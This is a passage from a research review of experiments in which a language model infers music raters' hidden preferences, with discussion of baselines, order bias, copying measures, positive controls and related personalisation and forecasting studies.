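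The model judged each pair of songs twice, once in each order, because an LLM's choice often depends on which option comes first. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026), which studied an LLM's choices between ways of running an emergency department, therefore compared its predictions with a benchmark that used presentation order alone.

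Hidaka and colleagues combined the two answers by adding the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave each song, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose the model gives song A 90% when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. Song A gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and song B gets 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the prediction is A. A constant bias towards the first position cancels out. *From Weights to Words* (2026) is stricter and keeps only the pairs for which both orders give the same answer. In the music experiment, that rule would have discarded between a quarter and two-fifths of the pairs, probably the hardest ones. Adding logarithms keeps them, but when the two answers conflict, the prediction follows the more confident one, and a model's confidence may be a poor guide to which answer is right.

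The researchers left out pairs in which the rater gave both items the same score, because these have no right answer, and pairs in which the model's own totals were equal.

The model judged the pairs in five contexts:

- nothing about the rater;
- the final description from one run of the loop;
- the full history of that run, with the hypotheses, pieces and rankings from all 20 rounds;
- both the description and the history;
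- the 60 pieces from diverse generation for the same starting song, in the rater's order of preference.

The empty context gives the model no information, so it measures the model's habits. Giving the description without the history tests a case missing from the earlier ablation, which always kept the history in the prompt. The full history contains more than the model saw at any one time during the loop, which was at most ten rounds. The model wrote the ranked examples without feedback, so they test whether the loop was needed at all. None of the contexts included the rater's formula or any scores.

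### Accuracy, and what to compare it with

| Rater | Nothing | Description | History | Description and history | Ranked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2–B2 range | 0.489 | 0.509 | 0.488 | 0.524 | 0.498 |
| Falling contour | 0.553 | 0.535 | 0.563 | 0.532 | 0.589 |
| 60-second duration | 0.532 | 0.510 | 0.523 | 0.525 | 0.546 |
| Sad | 0.525 | 0.488 | 0.459 | 0.480 | 0.456 |
| Rising contour and 150 BPM | 0.508 | 0.543 | 0.586 | 0.556 | 0.615 |

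The description and history didn't help the model predict preferences on the falling-contour pairs. It got 53.2% right with them and 55.3% with no information about the rater. Comparing the 53.2% only with the 50% expected by chance would have hidden this. For the sad rater, the predictions were less accurate with every context than with no information. Averaged over the five raters, accuracy was 52.1% with no information and 52.3% with the description and history.

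A model that has learned nothing about the rater's preferences can still score well above or below 50% if it chooses by some consistent but irrelevant rule. Suppose it always prefers the song with more bars. Its accuracy is then (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation between the number of bars and the rater's scores, which measures how well the two orders agree. If the two are unrelated, τ for 30 songs has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.13, so accuracy has a standard deviation of about 6.4 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for coin flips on 435 independent pairs. An irrelevant rule could therefore produce anything from 37% to 63% within two standard deviations, and every figure in the table falls in that range. The 0.553 for falling contour may be an accident of these 30 songs, but it is still the right benchmark because the other contexts were tested on the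 same songs.

In the C2–B2 range, the difference is statistically significant but very small. The description and history together beat all four other contexts, including no information (0.524 against 0.489). The standard deviation between the 30 starting songs was 0.037, which gives a standard error of about 0.007, so the difference of 0.035 is about five standard errors. That amounts to about 228 of the 435 pairs predicted correctly instead of 213, and the predictions are still wrong for about 48 pairs in 100. The test also treats 0.489 as exact and holds the 30 test songs fixed, so it provides little evidence about what would happen with 30 others.

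The small effect for the C2–B2 range rater is worth taking seriously because this was also the only rater for which deleting the description significantly slowed the loop. Its descriptions therefore probably contained something useful. For the two raters that involve contour, accuracy was lower when the description was added to the history.

Hidaka and colleagues also found that the description and history together led to significantly better predictions than both no information and the description alone for the combination of rising contour and 150 BPM. For the 60-second duration, the description and history led to significantly better predictions than the description alone. Higher scores in the loop were not associated with better predictions.

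Ranked examples alone did best for the rising contour with 150 BPM (0.615) and the falling contour (0.589), and narrowly for the 60-second duration (0.546). The tests covered only whether the description and history beat the other contexts, so they couldn't confirm an advantage for ranked examples. A rough calculation from the spread between starting songs puts the three gaps at about seven, three and three standard errors.

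One likely reason is that the ranked examples contain much more information. A complete order of 60 pieces shows which piece the rater prefers in each of the 1,770 pairs and carries up to 272 bits, while 20 rankings of four pieces carry at most about 125 bits, even counting ties. The examples are also more varied than a loop's pieces, which stay close to the current favourite. If a tester wants a model to learn a rater's taste and doesn't need the process to produce a good piece, the loop may be a poor use of 60 ratings.

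### Two checks on the model's choices

If the model has learned even a partly correct criterion, it should be more accurate on pairs whose scores are further apart. It should usually separate a song that scores 90 from one that scores 20, but do little better than chance on a pair scoring 51 and 50. A model that guesses at random would do equally badly on both. Hidaka and colleagues compared accuracy on the quarter of pairs with the smallest score differences and the quarter with the largest, using the predictions made with the description and history.

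| Rater | Accuracy, closest quarter | Accuracy, widest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| C2–B2 range | 0.453 | 0.584 |
| Falling contour | 0.510 | 0.549 |
| 60-second duration | 0.535 | 0.441 |
| Sad | 0.513 | 0.453 |
| Rising contour and 150 BPM | 0.468 | 0.598 |

Accuracy increased most clearly for the two raters for which the model did better with the description and history than with no information. This is some evidence that the model was using a feature related to the criterion. For the duration and sad raters, accuracy fell where the right answer should have been most obvious. Random guessing wouldn't produce a fall, so Hidaka and colleagues suggest that the model relied on some other cue, which matched the rater's preferences less often as the differences grew.

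That explanation is plausible, but a few songs could produce the same result. The duration score drops below 10 for any song more than 23 seconds from the target, so the widest gaps all involve a song that lasts close to a minute. The quarter of pairs with the widest gaps contains about 109 pairs, and four songs could account for 110 pairs. If the model happened to tend not to choose a few of the songs near 60 seconds, accuracy in that quarter would fall below a half. The researchers also reported this check for only one context, so the model's tendencies alone might produce the same slopes. They don't claim to know the cause.

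The other check measures how often the model changed its choice when the songs swapped places. It did so for 40.92% of pairs with no information, 31.40% with the description, 35.37% with the history, 25.24% with both and 37.85% with ranked examples. The description and history therefore made the model's choices more consistent, but those choices often didn't match the rater's. Of the pairs on which the uninformed model had changed its choice, 72.8% became consistent with the description and history, and the model was right on 52.9% of those.

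Any fixed idea, even a wrong one, would make the model's choices more consistent. Of the four informed contexts, ranked examples produced the least consistent choices but the highest average accuracy. A tester who had no answer key and judged the contexts by consistency instead would have picked the wrong one.

### Predicting one person's taste from examples

Benchmarks for personalised reward models, which estimate how much a particular user would like an answer, have had the same problems. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 2,830 pairs of answers to questions about art, lifestyle and society. One answer in each pair follows a user's own requirements and the other avoids them. They then tested general models without telling them anything about the user. Most scored well above the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 67% and 74%, depending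 on the subject, and Gemini 3 Flash between 72% and 76%.

Their explanation is that personal requirements partly overlap with what nearly everyone wants. The way the pairs were built may also have helped the models pick the preferred answers. Human annotators rated the preferred answers 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others 4.30 to 4.55, so general quality wasn't quite equal. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model, had also written the answers. Whatever the cause, a score of 70% on these pairs would not show that a system knew anything about individual users.

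Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, ran a test closer to the ranked examples in the music experiment. They trained small models, with half a billion and one billion parameters, to predict a user's next choice from that user's earlier choices in the prompt. Accuracy on three benchmarks ranged from about 51% to 60%, compared with about 49% to 58% for models given no user information. The highest accuracy, 60.5%, was only two points above the 58.4% that the same model reached without the user's choices.

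To see what the models took from the examples, Wang and colleagues swapped the labels, so that every answer the user had chosen became one the user had rejected. The swapped examples describe a person with the opposite taste, yet 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. The models did use the examples in some way, because including them raised one model's accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%. But on new pairs from the same benchmark, that model reached only 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as the topics a user had asked about before.

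The examples contained enough information to do better. Another method, which makes small changes to the model's weights for each user, reached 75% on the same benchmark and reversed 78% of its correct predictions after the swap. The poor result came from how the models used the examples in the prompt. But these models are much smaller than gpt-oss-120b, and a larger model may use the labels better.

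The same swap would be easy to make in the music experiment. With ranked examples, accuracy for the rising contour and 150 BPM was 0.615, about 11 points higher than with no information. If the model was using the ranks, reversing them should lower its accuracy to roughly 0.40, about 11 points below the no-information level. If accuracy stayed near 0.6, then reading those 60 pieces had changed the model's choices regardless of how the rater ranked them.

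*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) predicts a user's choices with a preference model fitted to that user and then with one fitted to a different, randomly chosen user. It counts only the difference in performance as a gain from personalisation. In the music experiment, this would mean giving the model another rater's history, which, unlike an empty prompt, keeps the prompt's length and format the same.

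The same work treats identifying a preference separately from predicting choices. On artificial data, where the true preferences are known, it counts how often a recovered preference resembles its own user's more than anyone else's. Hidaka and colleagues could run a similar test on their existing predictions by scoring each set against all sixteen formulas and checking whether the right rater's formula fits best. A model that relied only on its habits would match the same rater every time, so it could be right for at most one of the five. The test would show whether a small gain in accuracy is specific to the rater or comes from a preference that suits several raters.

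Models can predict preferences much more accurately after training. *PersRM-R1* (2025) describes a seven-billion-parameter model that predicted individual preferences with 93.8% and 94.6% accuracy on two test sets, compared with 67.8% and 69.2% for a general reward model of the same size. The model needed only a limited amount of personal data, but it had been trained for this task. Among models without such training, larger ones did better than smaller ones. Given these results, the near-chance predictions in the music experiment are unsurprising for a general model with fixed weights, and they do not suggest that the task is impossible.

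### Whether failed prediction means that there is no criterion

Hidaka and colleagues report no positive control, so we can't tell from the accuracy table whether the model failed to learn what the raters liked or inferred a good rule and then failed to apply it to the scores.

Applying a rule to a musical score can be hard. To judge duration, the model has to count the bars, multiply by the beats in each bar and divide by the tempo. A song with 24 bars of three beats at 90 BPM lasts 48 seconds, and one with 32 bars of four beats at 120 BPM lasts 64 seconds, so the rater who prefers songs closest to 60 seconds chooses the longer one. But if the shorter song repeats its last six bars, it lasts exactly 60 seconds and the rater chooses it instead. A model that misses the repeat sign predicts the wrong preference even though it knows the rule.

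Independent evidence suggests that models find such tasks difficult. *Musical Score Understanding Benchmark* (2025) found that current models struggled with questions about complete scores, although they did better with ABC notation than with images of the page. *Can LLMs understand LilyPond?* (2026) reports that music benchmarks consistently find a gap between recognising things in a score and reasoning about them. Hidaka and colleagues point out that descending lines are directly visible in ABC notation, yet predictions for that rater didn't improve. This counts against the idea that visibility is enough, although the model still has to pick out the top line from several voices.

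The model also ran at its low reasoning setting. The formatting problems that justified this setting in the loop hardly matter here, because the model only has to choose one of two songs. More reasoning should help it count the beats in each song.

The model may also have learned something that applies only to pieces similar to the loop's own output. The held-back pieces are full art songs, while a successful loop can end with one melody note and one chord per bar. A rule like "keep one note per bar" may help improve such sparse pieces but give no guidance on art songs.

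One experiment could separate most of these explanations by comparing the model's predictions in three contexts: the true rule in words, the true rule with the relevant measurement for each song (such as its length in seconds), and the history from the loop.

| Told the rule | Told the rule and given measurements | Given the history | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The model inferred the rule, or one that agrees with it on these songs |
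| High | High | Low | The model did not infer a usable rule |
| Low | High | Low | The model can't read the feature from the score, and may or may not have inferred the rule |
| Low | Low | Low | The model misunderstands the task, or the test has a fault |

If the model can't read the feature, the experimenter can add measurements of many features, relevant and irrelevant, to the history and to the test songs. Continued failure would be good evidence that the model couldn't infer the rule from the rankings. Success would be slightly harder to interpret, because a list of features also suggests which rules to consider. The experimenter should run every test at low and high reasoning effort, and repeat the tests on pairs of pieces from other runs of the loop. High accuracy on those pairs but not on the held-back songs would mean that the model had learned something that applies only to the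 kind of pieces the loop produces.

This control would need only 5 × 870 = 4,350 judgements for five raters, because the true rule doesn't depend on the starting song. That is less than 1% of the roughly 523,000 that the original task required. The sad rater is the exception, because nobody can write down Music2Emo's rule in a sentence.

A positive control, in which the model is told the rule, also shows how large a gain was possible. For the C2–B2 range, the description and history raised accuracy from 0.489 to 0.524. This increase would be 32% of the possible gain if the model reached only 0.60 in the control, but less than 8% if it reached 0.95. An accuracy of 0.524 could therefore mean that the model had learned a good part of the rule or hardly any of it.

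Until someone runs the control, the evidence supports only the conclusion that this model, at this setting, couldn't use its descriptions and histories to rank new songs reliably. The same contexts improved newly written music for more raters than they improved predictions for, which is another reason not to treat the failure as proof that the model learned nothing.

### Forecasting the effect of the next change

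An optimiser can also forecast the effect of its next change during optimisation, before the rater responds. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around such forecasts. A coding agent repeatedly edits a scaffold, the program that surrounds a fixed language model and manages its memory, tools and answers. The agent keeps a document of beliefs about how edits affect results, each with a confidence level and the evidence for and against it. Before every evaluation, it writes down which tasks should improve, by how much, and what would prove the forecast wrong. Afterwards, it compares the forecast with the results and revises the beliefs involved.

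In one run, the tasks were practical questions that required web browsing and other tools. The agent predicted that answering from a short summary of the evidence would raise the pass rate on tasks with long records by at least 0.10. The change fixed five tasks but broke four others, because the summary also replaced answers that were already right. The agent then used the summary only when the main answer was empty or a placeholder. Five more tasks passed, none got worse, and the overall pass rate rose from 0.450 to 0.575. The prediction was useful because it showed which belief needed correcting, while a total score would have shown only that the first change gained one task.

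The full system outperformed the same loop without the document on held-out tasks in all five benchmarks, by 2 to 15 percentage points, with one run of each per benchmark. That could happen even if the document's content were worthless, for instance if writing forecasts makes the agent more careful. Chen and colleagues therefore gave the document to a fresh model that had not designed the edits. It read 40 past edits from four runs and forecast which types of question each edit would help or hurt. For comparison, it also made forecasts without the document and with a scrambled copy that had the same length, format and vocabulary but false conclusions.

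| Document | Forecast improvements that occurred | Forecast declines that occurred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.441 | 0.142 |
| Scrambled | 0.460 | 0.181 |
| Intact | 0.538 | 0.217 |

The scrambled copy is a valuable control that the music experiment lacks. It produces about a fifth of the gain in forecasting improvements and about half of the gain in forecasting declines, so part of the benefit comes from having any such document, true or false. The rest of the gain is evidence that the content matters. Two LLM judges, blind to which forecast was which, each preferred the forecast made with the intact document in 26 cases and the one made with the scrambled copy in 12.

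The 40 edits amount to only four independent cases, because edits from the same run share a document and a search history. All four cases point the same way, which gives p = 0.125, the lowest value a two-sided sign test can produce with four cases. Hindsight may also have improved the forecasts. The fresh model received the final document from each run with only the record of the edit in question removed, so beliefs that the agent had revised because of that edit could remain. Even with the intact document, nearly four out of five of the declines the model forecast didn't happen.

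The optimiser's forecasts during the run were a poor measure of what it had learned. In two runs of 30 rounds, it predicted a net improvement all 60 times, as the instructions more or less required. In one run, its hit rate for improvements fell from 0.464 in the first half to 0.244 in the second, partly because improvements became rarer as the scaffold got better. The share of question types that improved fell from 0.389 to 0.267. Relative to this base rate, the hit rate fell much less, from 0.076 above to 0.022 below, so the raw figures exaggerate any worsening in the optimiser's beliefs. In the other run, the advantage over the base rate barely changed, from 0.067 to 0.050. As with preferences between songs, forecasts need to be compared with what someone could get right without knowing anything.

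*Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) compares old and new forecasters on the same edits, which avoids the problem of a changing base rate. The forecaster is a program that uses an LLM to predict how a change to an agent will affect each task, and the system rewrites this program every five rounds based on its errors. The rewritten version forecast later edits more accurately than the old one in 19 of 28 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, chance would give 19 or more about 4% of the time, but they came from only five runs. On a fixed set of early edits, the final forecasters had 8.7% to 24.4% less error than the original ones. This is weaker evidence, since the rewriting could draw on those edits.

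A test in a new subject is more convincing. Xie and colleagues used a forecaster developed on paper reviewing and robotics to help improve an agent that grades mathematics. Median accuracy on new grading tasks was four points higher than with a fresh forecaster. All five runs used the same transferred forecaster, so another one might do worse. Forecasts may also help the search. *WMLLM* (2026), which makes an agent predict the properties of molecules before testing them, attributes more of the improvement to explicit prediction than to using a larger model.

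Forecasting would be easy to add to the music loop. After writing its three pieces, the model would predict how the rater will rank them against the reference. The reference usually wins late in a run, so correctly predicting that it will win again is weak evidence that the model has learned the criterion. Forecasts about changes that should lower the score are better evidence. In the run that reached 100 without any mention of rising lines, the experimenter could ask the model to predict the rank of the same tune played backwards. The tune's score would fall from 100 to 0. A model that relied on its own description would predict a high rank, because the reversed tune would still be in A major, with two voices and an even rhythm.

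## Asking for new work from what was learned

A model that can't predict which of two songs a rater prefers may still be able to write a song the rater likes. Hidaka and colleagues tested this with the five raters and five contexts from the prediction task. For each run and context, gpt-oss-120b wrote 30 pieces intended to be ones the rater would value highly. Each piece came from a separate call with the same prompt and a different random seed, so the model had no access to its other attempts or their scores. The instructions forbade exact copies of pieces in the context but allowed reuse of their features.

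The model wrote 18,000 pieces in total for the four contexts with information about a rater. The empty context is the same for every rater and starting song, so the model wrote one set of 30 pieces for it, and all five raters scored that set. The table gives the mean scores.

| Rater | Nothing | Description | History | Description and history | Ranked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2–B2 range | 83.70 | 85.33 | 85.84 | 87.63 | 83.02 |
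| Falling contour | 49.55 | 41.96 | 44.78 | 48.76 | 48.72 |
| 60-second duration | 6.62 | 13.03 | 23.99 | 24.39 | 18.63 |
| Sad | 66.14 | 61.37 | 65.05 | 70.87 | 74.02 |
| Rising contour and 150 BPM | 48.39 | 51.99 | 52.70 | 56.09 | 42.45 |

With both the description and the history, the model did significantly better than with no information for every rater except falling contour. The gain for the C2–B2 range looks small because scores on that function lie close together. As a share of the remaining gap, it is

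(87.63 − 83.70) / (100 − 83.70) = 3.93 / 16.30, or about 24%.

The mean for the 60-second duration rose by many more points, from 6.62 to 24.39, but closed only 19% of the gap. Inverting the C2–B2 formula puts the notes about 1.8 octaves from the range when the model had no information and 1.3 octaves when it did, as if it had lowered everything by five or six semitones.

For falling contour, the mean went from 49.55 to 48.76. A tune that goes down about as often as it goes up scores 50, so neither mean suggests that the model favoured falling lines. The description alone seems to have lowered the score, to a mean of 41.96. The model tends to write rising lines when it simplifies a piece, and this tendency may have influenced the advice it wrote for itself.

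The duration gain may have little to do with the rater. The empty context contained no songs, while the history held 60 pieces from a loop that began with an art song. If the model writes very short tunes without examples, any collection of longer pieces would bring its output closer to a minute. The researchers could check this without generating anything new by applying the duration formula to the pieces written for the other four raters. If those also average about 24, the model picked up the usual length of the songs in its prompt, not the rater's preference.

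### The average piece and the best piece

The model with no information produced the best single piece for duration, which scored 99.73 and was within 0.03 seconds of one minute long. It also produced the best single piece for falling contour, which scored 75.00, meaning that three in four moves went down.

These results are consistent with the table. The piece that scored 99.73 accounts for half of the uninformed model's mean duration score, contributing 3.32 of the 6.62 points (99.73 / 30). The other 29 pieces average 3.4, the score of a piece 34 seconds off target. So the uninformed model nearly always missed by a long way and once hit the target by luck.

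A context can also raise the mean score but lower the maximum, because it can make the pieces more alike. The best of 30 independent draws is typically about two standard deviations above the mean. Suppose uninformed pieces average 50 with a standard deviation of 12, and informed pieces average 55 with a standard deviation of 8. The best of 30 uninformed pieces would then score about 74, and the best of 30 informed pieces about 71.

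The mean is better evidence of learning than the maximum, because a model that has learned the criterion should be able to apply it every time. The maximum is also noisier here, since the uninformed figure comes from a single set of 30 pieces, and another set might contain nothing close to a minute. The maximum is the relevant measure for someone who can listen to 30 pieces and keep one.

### Measuring distance from the old pieces

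The ban on exact copies doesn't stop a model from taking the best piece in its history and changing a few notes. To look for this, Hidaka and colleagues turned every piece into audio and passed it through a model that produces an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar recordings get similar lists. The model, which *MERT* (2023) describes, learned from music by predicting hidden stretches of recordings. The distance between two embeddings z and z* is the cosine distance, which *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) also uses to compare music:

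d(z, z*) = 1 − (z · z*) / (‖z‖ ‖z*‖).

Here z · z* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖z‖ is the length of z. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. Vectors that point in the same direction have a distance of zero.

The researchers measured the distance from each new piece to the closest of the 60 pieces from the same run of the loop. When the model had only the description, and so had never seen those 60 pieces, this distance averaged between 0.054 and 0.067, depending on the rater. With the history in the prompt, it averaged about 0.03. As a rough comparison, the average distance from a starting song to its nearest neighbour was 0.051. This comparison slightly exaggerates how close the new pieces are, because each has 60 possible matches while a starting song has only 29. The average distance to all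 60 pieces hardly changed when the history was included, which suggests that the history made some new pieces more similar to particular old ones.

Closer pieces also scored higher. When the model had both the description and the history, the average rank correlation between minimum distance and score within a run was between −0.13 and −0.20, which is weak but significant for all five raters. The researchers also compared runs to see whether scores rose more when adding the history to the description brought the pieces closer. For three raters, the correlation between the increase in closeness and the rise in mean score was significant, at 0.47 to 0.51, so closeness could account for about a quarter of the variation in gains. For the rising contour with 150 BPM, scores rose without this correlation.

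None of this establishes that copying raised the scores. The loop's better pieces suit the rater, so a model that had learned the criterion and applied it without copying would also tend to write pieces close to them. The missing relation for the rising contour with 150 BPM doesn't rule out copying either, because the model could have copied a tempo marking and a melodic shape that the embedding barely captures.

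The embedding misses some musical information. Hidaka and colleagues averaged MERT's final layer over the length of the piece, which discards much of the order of events. A tune and its reversal might therefore get similar embeddings, even though the contour raters score them as opposites. *What Makes a Good Layer?* (Kanatas, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compared the layers of twelve music models, including this version of MERT. In models of MERT's type, middle layers did better than the final one, and information about key and pitch was most usable about 30% of the way through the layers.

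Listening tests point to a similar weakness. Batlle-Roca, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches*, asked 83 experts which of two excerpts better matched a third in melody, harmony, rhythm, voice or timbre. For music composed by people, two embedding measures agreed well with the experts on rhythm, voice and timbre. A measure designed to recognise cover versions did best on melody and harmony. MERT wasn't tested, but if it behaves like the other embeddings, two pieces separated by a small distance may share instruments and rhythm but have different tunes. Batlle-Roca and colleagues also warn that similarity can't show how a model produced a piece.

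A tester should therefore use more than one measure, as *Towards Assessing Data Replication in Music Generation with Music Similarity Metrics* (2024) recommends. *SSIMuse* (2025) would be a useful addition for the music experiment, which has the written notes. It compares written notes instead of recordings and can detect a single copied bar, even at a different speed.

### A test in which copying fails

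A more direct test uses a task where copying and applying the rule give different results. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, did this with invented words. A prompt might define the endings -or as "big", -il as "small", -um as "one" and -nak as "many". The model sees examples of three of the four combinations, including *zud-or-um* for one big zud, and has to produce the word for many big wugs. Applying the rule gives *wug-or-nak*, while copying the ending of the nearest example gives *wug-or-um*. Of 17 models, six clearly favoured the copied answer, eight favoured the correct one and three were in between. Size alone didn't determine which answer a model favoured, since one with 12 billion parameters copied while one with 1.7 billion applied the rule.

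The researchers also deleted the nearest example from the prompt. This weakened the copied answer, while deleting unrelated lines had little effect. The same test would work on the music histories. The tester finds the old piece closest to each new one, deletes it and generates again, then repeats this with a randomly chosen piece of similar rank. If scores fall much further after deleting the closest piece, the model was relying on it.

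For a stricter test, the tester can forbid the features that the loop's best pieces share. *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (2024) does something similar with programming problems. A model solves a problem, the experimenters identify a technique in the solution, such as recursion, and the model has to solve the problem again without it. In the music run that reached 100 for rising contour, the shared features were A major, two voices, one melody note per bar and an even rhythm. The tester could ask for a piece in E minor with one voice, at least three notes per bar and a dotted rhythm, and reject any piece that copies more than four notes in a row from the history. A melody can still rise under these conditions without running out of higher notes, because repeated notes don't count as moves. A model that had learned only its own description would have very little left to reuse.

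The tester first has to write at least one piece that obeys the restrictions and scores close to 100. Restrictions can also lower or raise scores by themselves, and a list of forbidden features might hint at what the rater likes. The model therefore needs to write with the same list of restrictions both when it has no information and when it has the true rule. The tester should then measure how far the history moves the mean score from the no-information mean towards the true-rule mean.

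Examples can influence a model's output in ways nobody requested, so it is worth restricting what the model may reuse. In *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025), a model wrote more novel answers on two of the paper's datasets when the five examples in its prompt were unusually novel. Measuring distance from the history can't detect copying from training data. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) found that small models wrote less novel text from an empty prompt than when continuing a document, so even the uninformed pieces may be less original than they seem.

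### Better writing without better judging

The description and history together raised the mean score for four of the five raters, but the model's predictions with the same contexts stayed near chance. Reuse is probably part of the explanation, because a model can edit the top-ranked piece in its history without knowing why it ranked first, but this doesn't help it choose between two unfamiliar songs. However, the description alone, with no pieces to edit, also raised the mean for the C2–B2 range, the 60-second duration and the rising contour with 150 BPM. The description must therefore have contained some useful information, unless the means without the description or history were low by chance.

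The loop only prompted the model to compose, so the model's hypotheses and descriptions are mostly about what to write next. Yang and colleagues found that further training improved the use of the prompt that was practised and left other uses unchanged. The parallel is loose, because the music model had no further training. Still, Hidaka and colleagues suggest adding prediction to the loop, which would at least fill the history with comparisons.

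The two tasks also used different material, since the model was free to write sparse pieces but had to judge full art songs. The fairest comparison would be to have the model judge the pieces it had just written. Each set of 30 gives 435 pairs, as many as the held-back songs. If accuracy is much higher on these pairs, the difficulty lies in the art songs.

The two tasks also had different baselines. Without information about the rater, the model was still given two real songs in the prediction task but none in the generation task. A rater's history could therefore help the model write simply by showing what an art song looks like, which would not help it predict.

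The results for ranked examples count against the view that writing is simply the easier task. For the rising contour with 150 BPM, ranked examples led to the best predictions of any context but the worst pieces, while the reverse was true for the sad rater. The 60 diverse pieces may have shown what the rising-contour rater liked but included few good examples to imitate, which would explain the first result. The loop had beaten diverse generation for this rater and one other.

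### From the generative AI paradox to newer evidence

*The Generative AI Paradox* proposed in 2023 that models can produce expert work without understanding it because their training directly rewards them for reproducing such work. It tested models by having them choose between answers and by asking them questions about what they had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then said that the story mentioned only one sketch. The hypothesis is that a model understands less than a person who writes equally well. It does not claim that a model always writes better than it judges.

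Later work has found cases where models check better than they produce, and cases where they do the reverse. *The Future of Facts* (2026) explains why checking a fact can be easier than producing it. A check may need only "true" or "false", while an answer needs a sequence of words, each of which can go wrong. This matters less in music, where many pieces can satisfy a rater. Yang and colleagues' invented words are closer to the factual case because only one form is right. The model they followed most closely began picking the right form more often than chance after about 1.5 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training, but needed about 3.6 trillion to write it without being given options.

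A model's ability to answer questions may be linked to its ability to judge answers. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that models judged answers more accurately when they could answer the question themselves. It cautions that this is not enough to establish a link, and easy questions would produce the same pattern.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) separates writing from judging more cleanly. It follows two families of seven-billion-parameter models through training, both as writers of short stories and as judges. Training made the stories more predictable, by 7% to 9% in one family and about 24% in the other, as measured by a model from the opposite family. The judges' preference for predictable stories grew by less than one percentage point, although with only ten writing prompts the data can't rule out growth of up to about five points on the most different pairs.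 What a model tends to write can therefore change separately from what it prefers.

Before any preference was measured, each judge was tested on whether it could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. All the judges passed when asked which text was "better", but every trained judge failed when asked which was "more creative". One chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. The music prediction task needs a similar check, for example comparing a song with a copy moved two octaves away from the rater's preferred range, as stated in the prompt.

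A model may also use information that it doesn't identify as relevant. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) took words whose deletion changed a model's prediction and asked the same model whether deleting them would make a difference. Qwen models wrongly answered no in 31% to 80% of cases, and Gemma models in 11% to 46%. The music history could likewise affect what the model writes without affecting its answer to a direct question.

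Training can narrow the gap between how a model judges answers and how it writes them. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) derives a relation between how likely a model is to write an answer and how strongly it approves of that answer when asked. Training models to satisfy this relation improved their results on classification, following instructions and writing code.

The same pairing of probabilities suggests a way to test the music model's knowledge without asking it to judge. Because its weights are public, an experimenter can calculate how likely it is to write any given song. For a held-back song A, let

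s(A) = log P(A | history) − log P(A | no history).

The score s(A) is positive if the history makes the model more likely to write A. The second term removes the effect of the song's initial probability. If s(A) is greater than s(B), the test counts A as preferred. If these preferences matched the rater's much better than the model's direct answers do, the history would contain usable information that the model fails to apply when asked. The experimenter would also need to repeat the calculation with shuffled rankings, because a history makes any song that resembles its pieces more likely, even if those pieces lost.

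## Changing the inputs, the judge or the task

In the music experiment, the rater whose rankings the model had already read also judged its new pieces. A tester can change more than the experiment did. The smallest change is to use new inputs, such as topics the model hasn't written about, with the same judge and task. The tester can also show the same work to another judge who should apply the same criterion, or move to a different task, where the right criterion may differ too. It helps to change one thing at a time, because if a model fails when the topic, judge and task have all changed, the tester can't tell which change was responsible.

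| What changes | What success makes unlikely | What could still explain success |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The gain came from features of particular items | The model learned a quirk of the judge |
| Judge | The gain came from a quirk of the original judge | Both judges share the quirk |
| Task | The gain came from rules that fit only one task | The rules are general good advice that needed no feedback |

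### New topics for a hidden rubric

*Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026), from Fulcrum Research, describes a test with new inputs. An agent has to find out what earns a poem a high score from a judge. The agent writes a prompt, a second model uses it to write poems on a set of training topics, and the judge scores each poem against a rubric that the agent can't see. Each score uses one label from a fixed budget, and the agent can send as many batches as the budget allows. At the end, the agent submits one prompt, which the second model uses to write poems on topics held back from the run.

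The rubrics draw on the styles of different poets. They add up points for separate features, so finding one feature already raises the score. Some rubrics are harder than others, and the researchers therefore use a normalised score:

normalised score = (S − B) / (R − B)

S is the judge's mean score when the writer gets the submitted prompt, B is the mean when the writer gets no guidance, and R is the mean when the writer sees the hidden rubric. A score of 0 means the agent's prompt did no better than no guidance, and 1 means it did as well as the rubric. Scores above 1 are possible because seeing the rubric doesn't guarantee the best poems. The formula includes both a no-information condition and a positive control, which the music experiment lacked.

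The researchers ran each optimiser three times on each of five rubrics. The optimisers were Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Fable 5 and Haiku 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Opus 4.6 always judged the poems and Haiku 4.5 always wrote them. Final scores rose with the label budget, except that Fable 5 did not improve with the largest budget. It did best with small budgets, but scored close to Opus 4.6 with the largest.

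In one run, Fable 5 had 1,000 labels to work out the Milton rubric, the hardest of the five. It began by screening styles. A generic request for skilled poetry scored 3.3, free verse 3.0, traditional formal verse 3.4 and high Romantic verse 4.1. It spent four batches testing how the judge used its scale and three looking for features in the scored poems. Over the next 14 batches it combined features that seemed to help, and the mean score rose from 4.67 to a peak of 6.53. It then ran three batches of counter-tests, which scored 3.42, 5.17 and 4.00. People playing Wason's number game often skip such tests, but here they used only 36 labels, and low scores along the way don't count against the final prompt.

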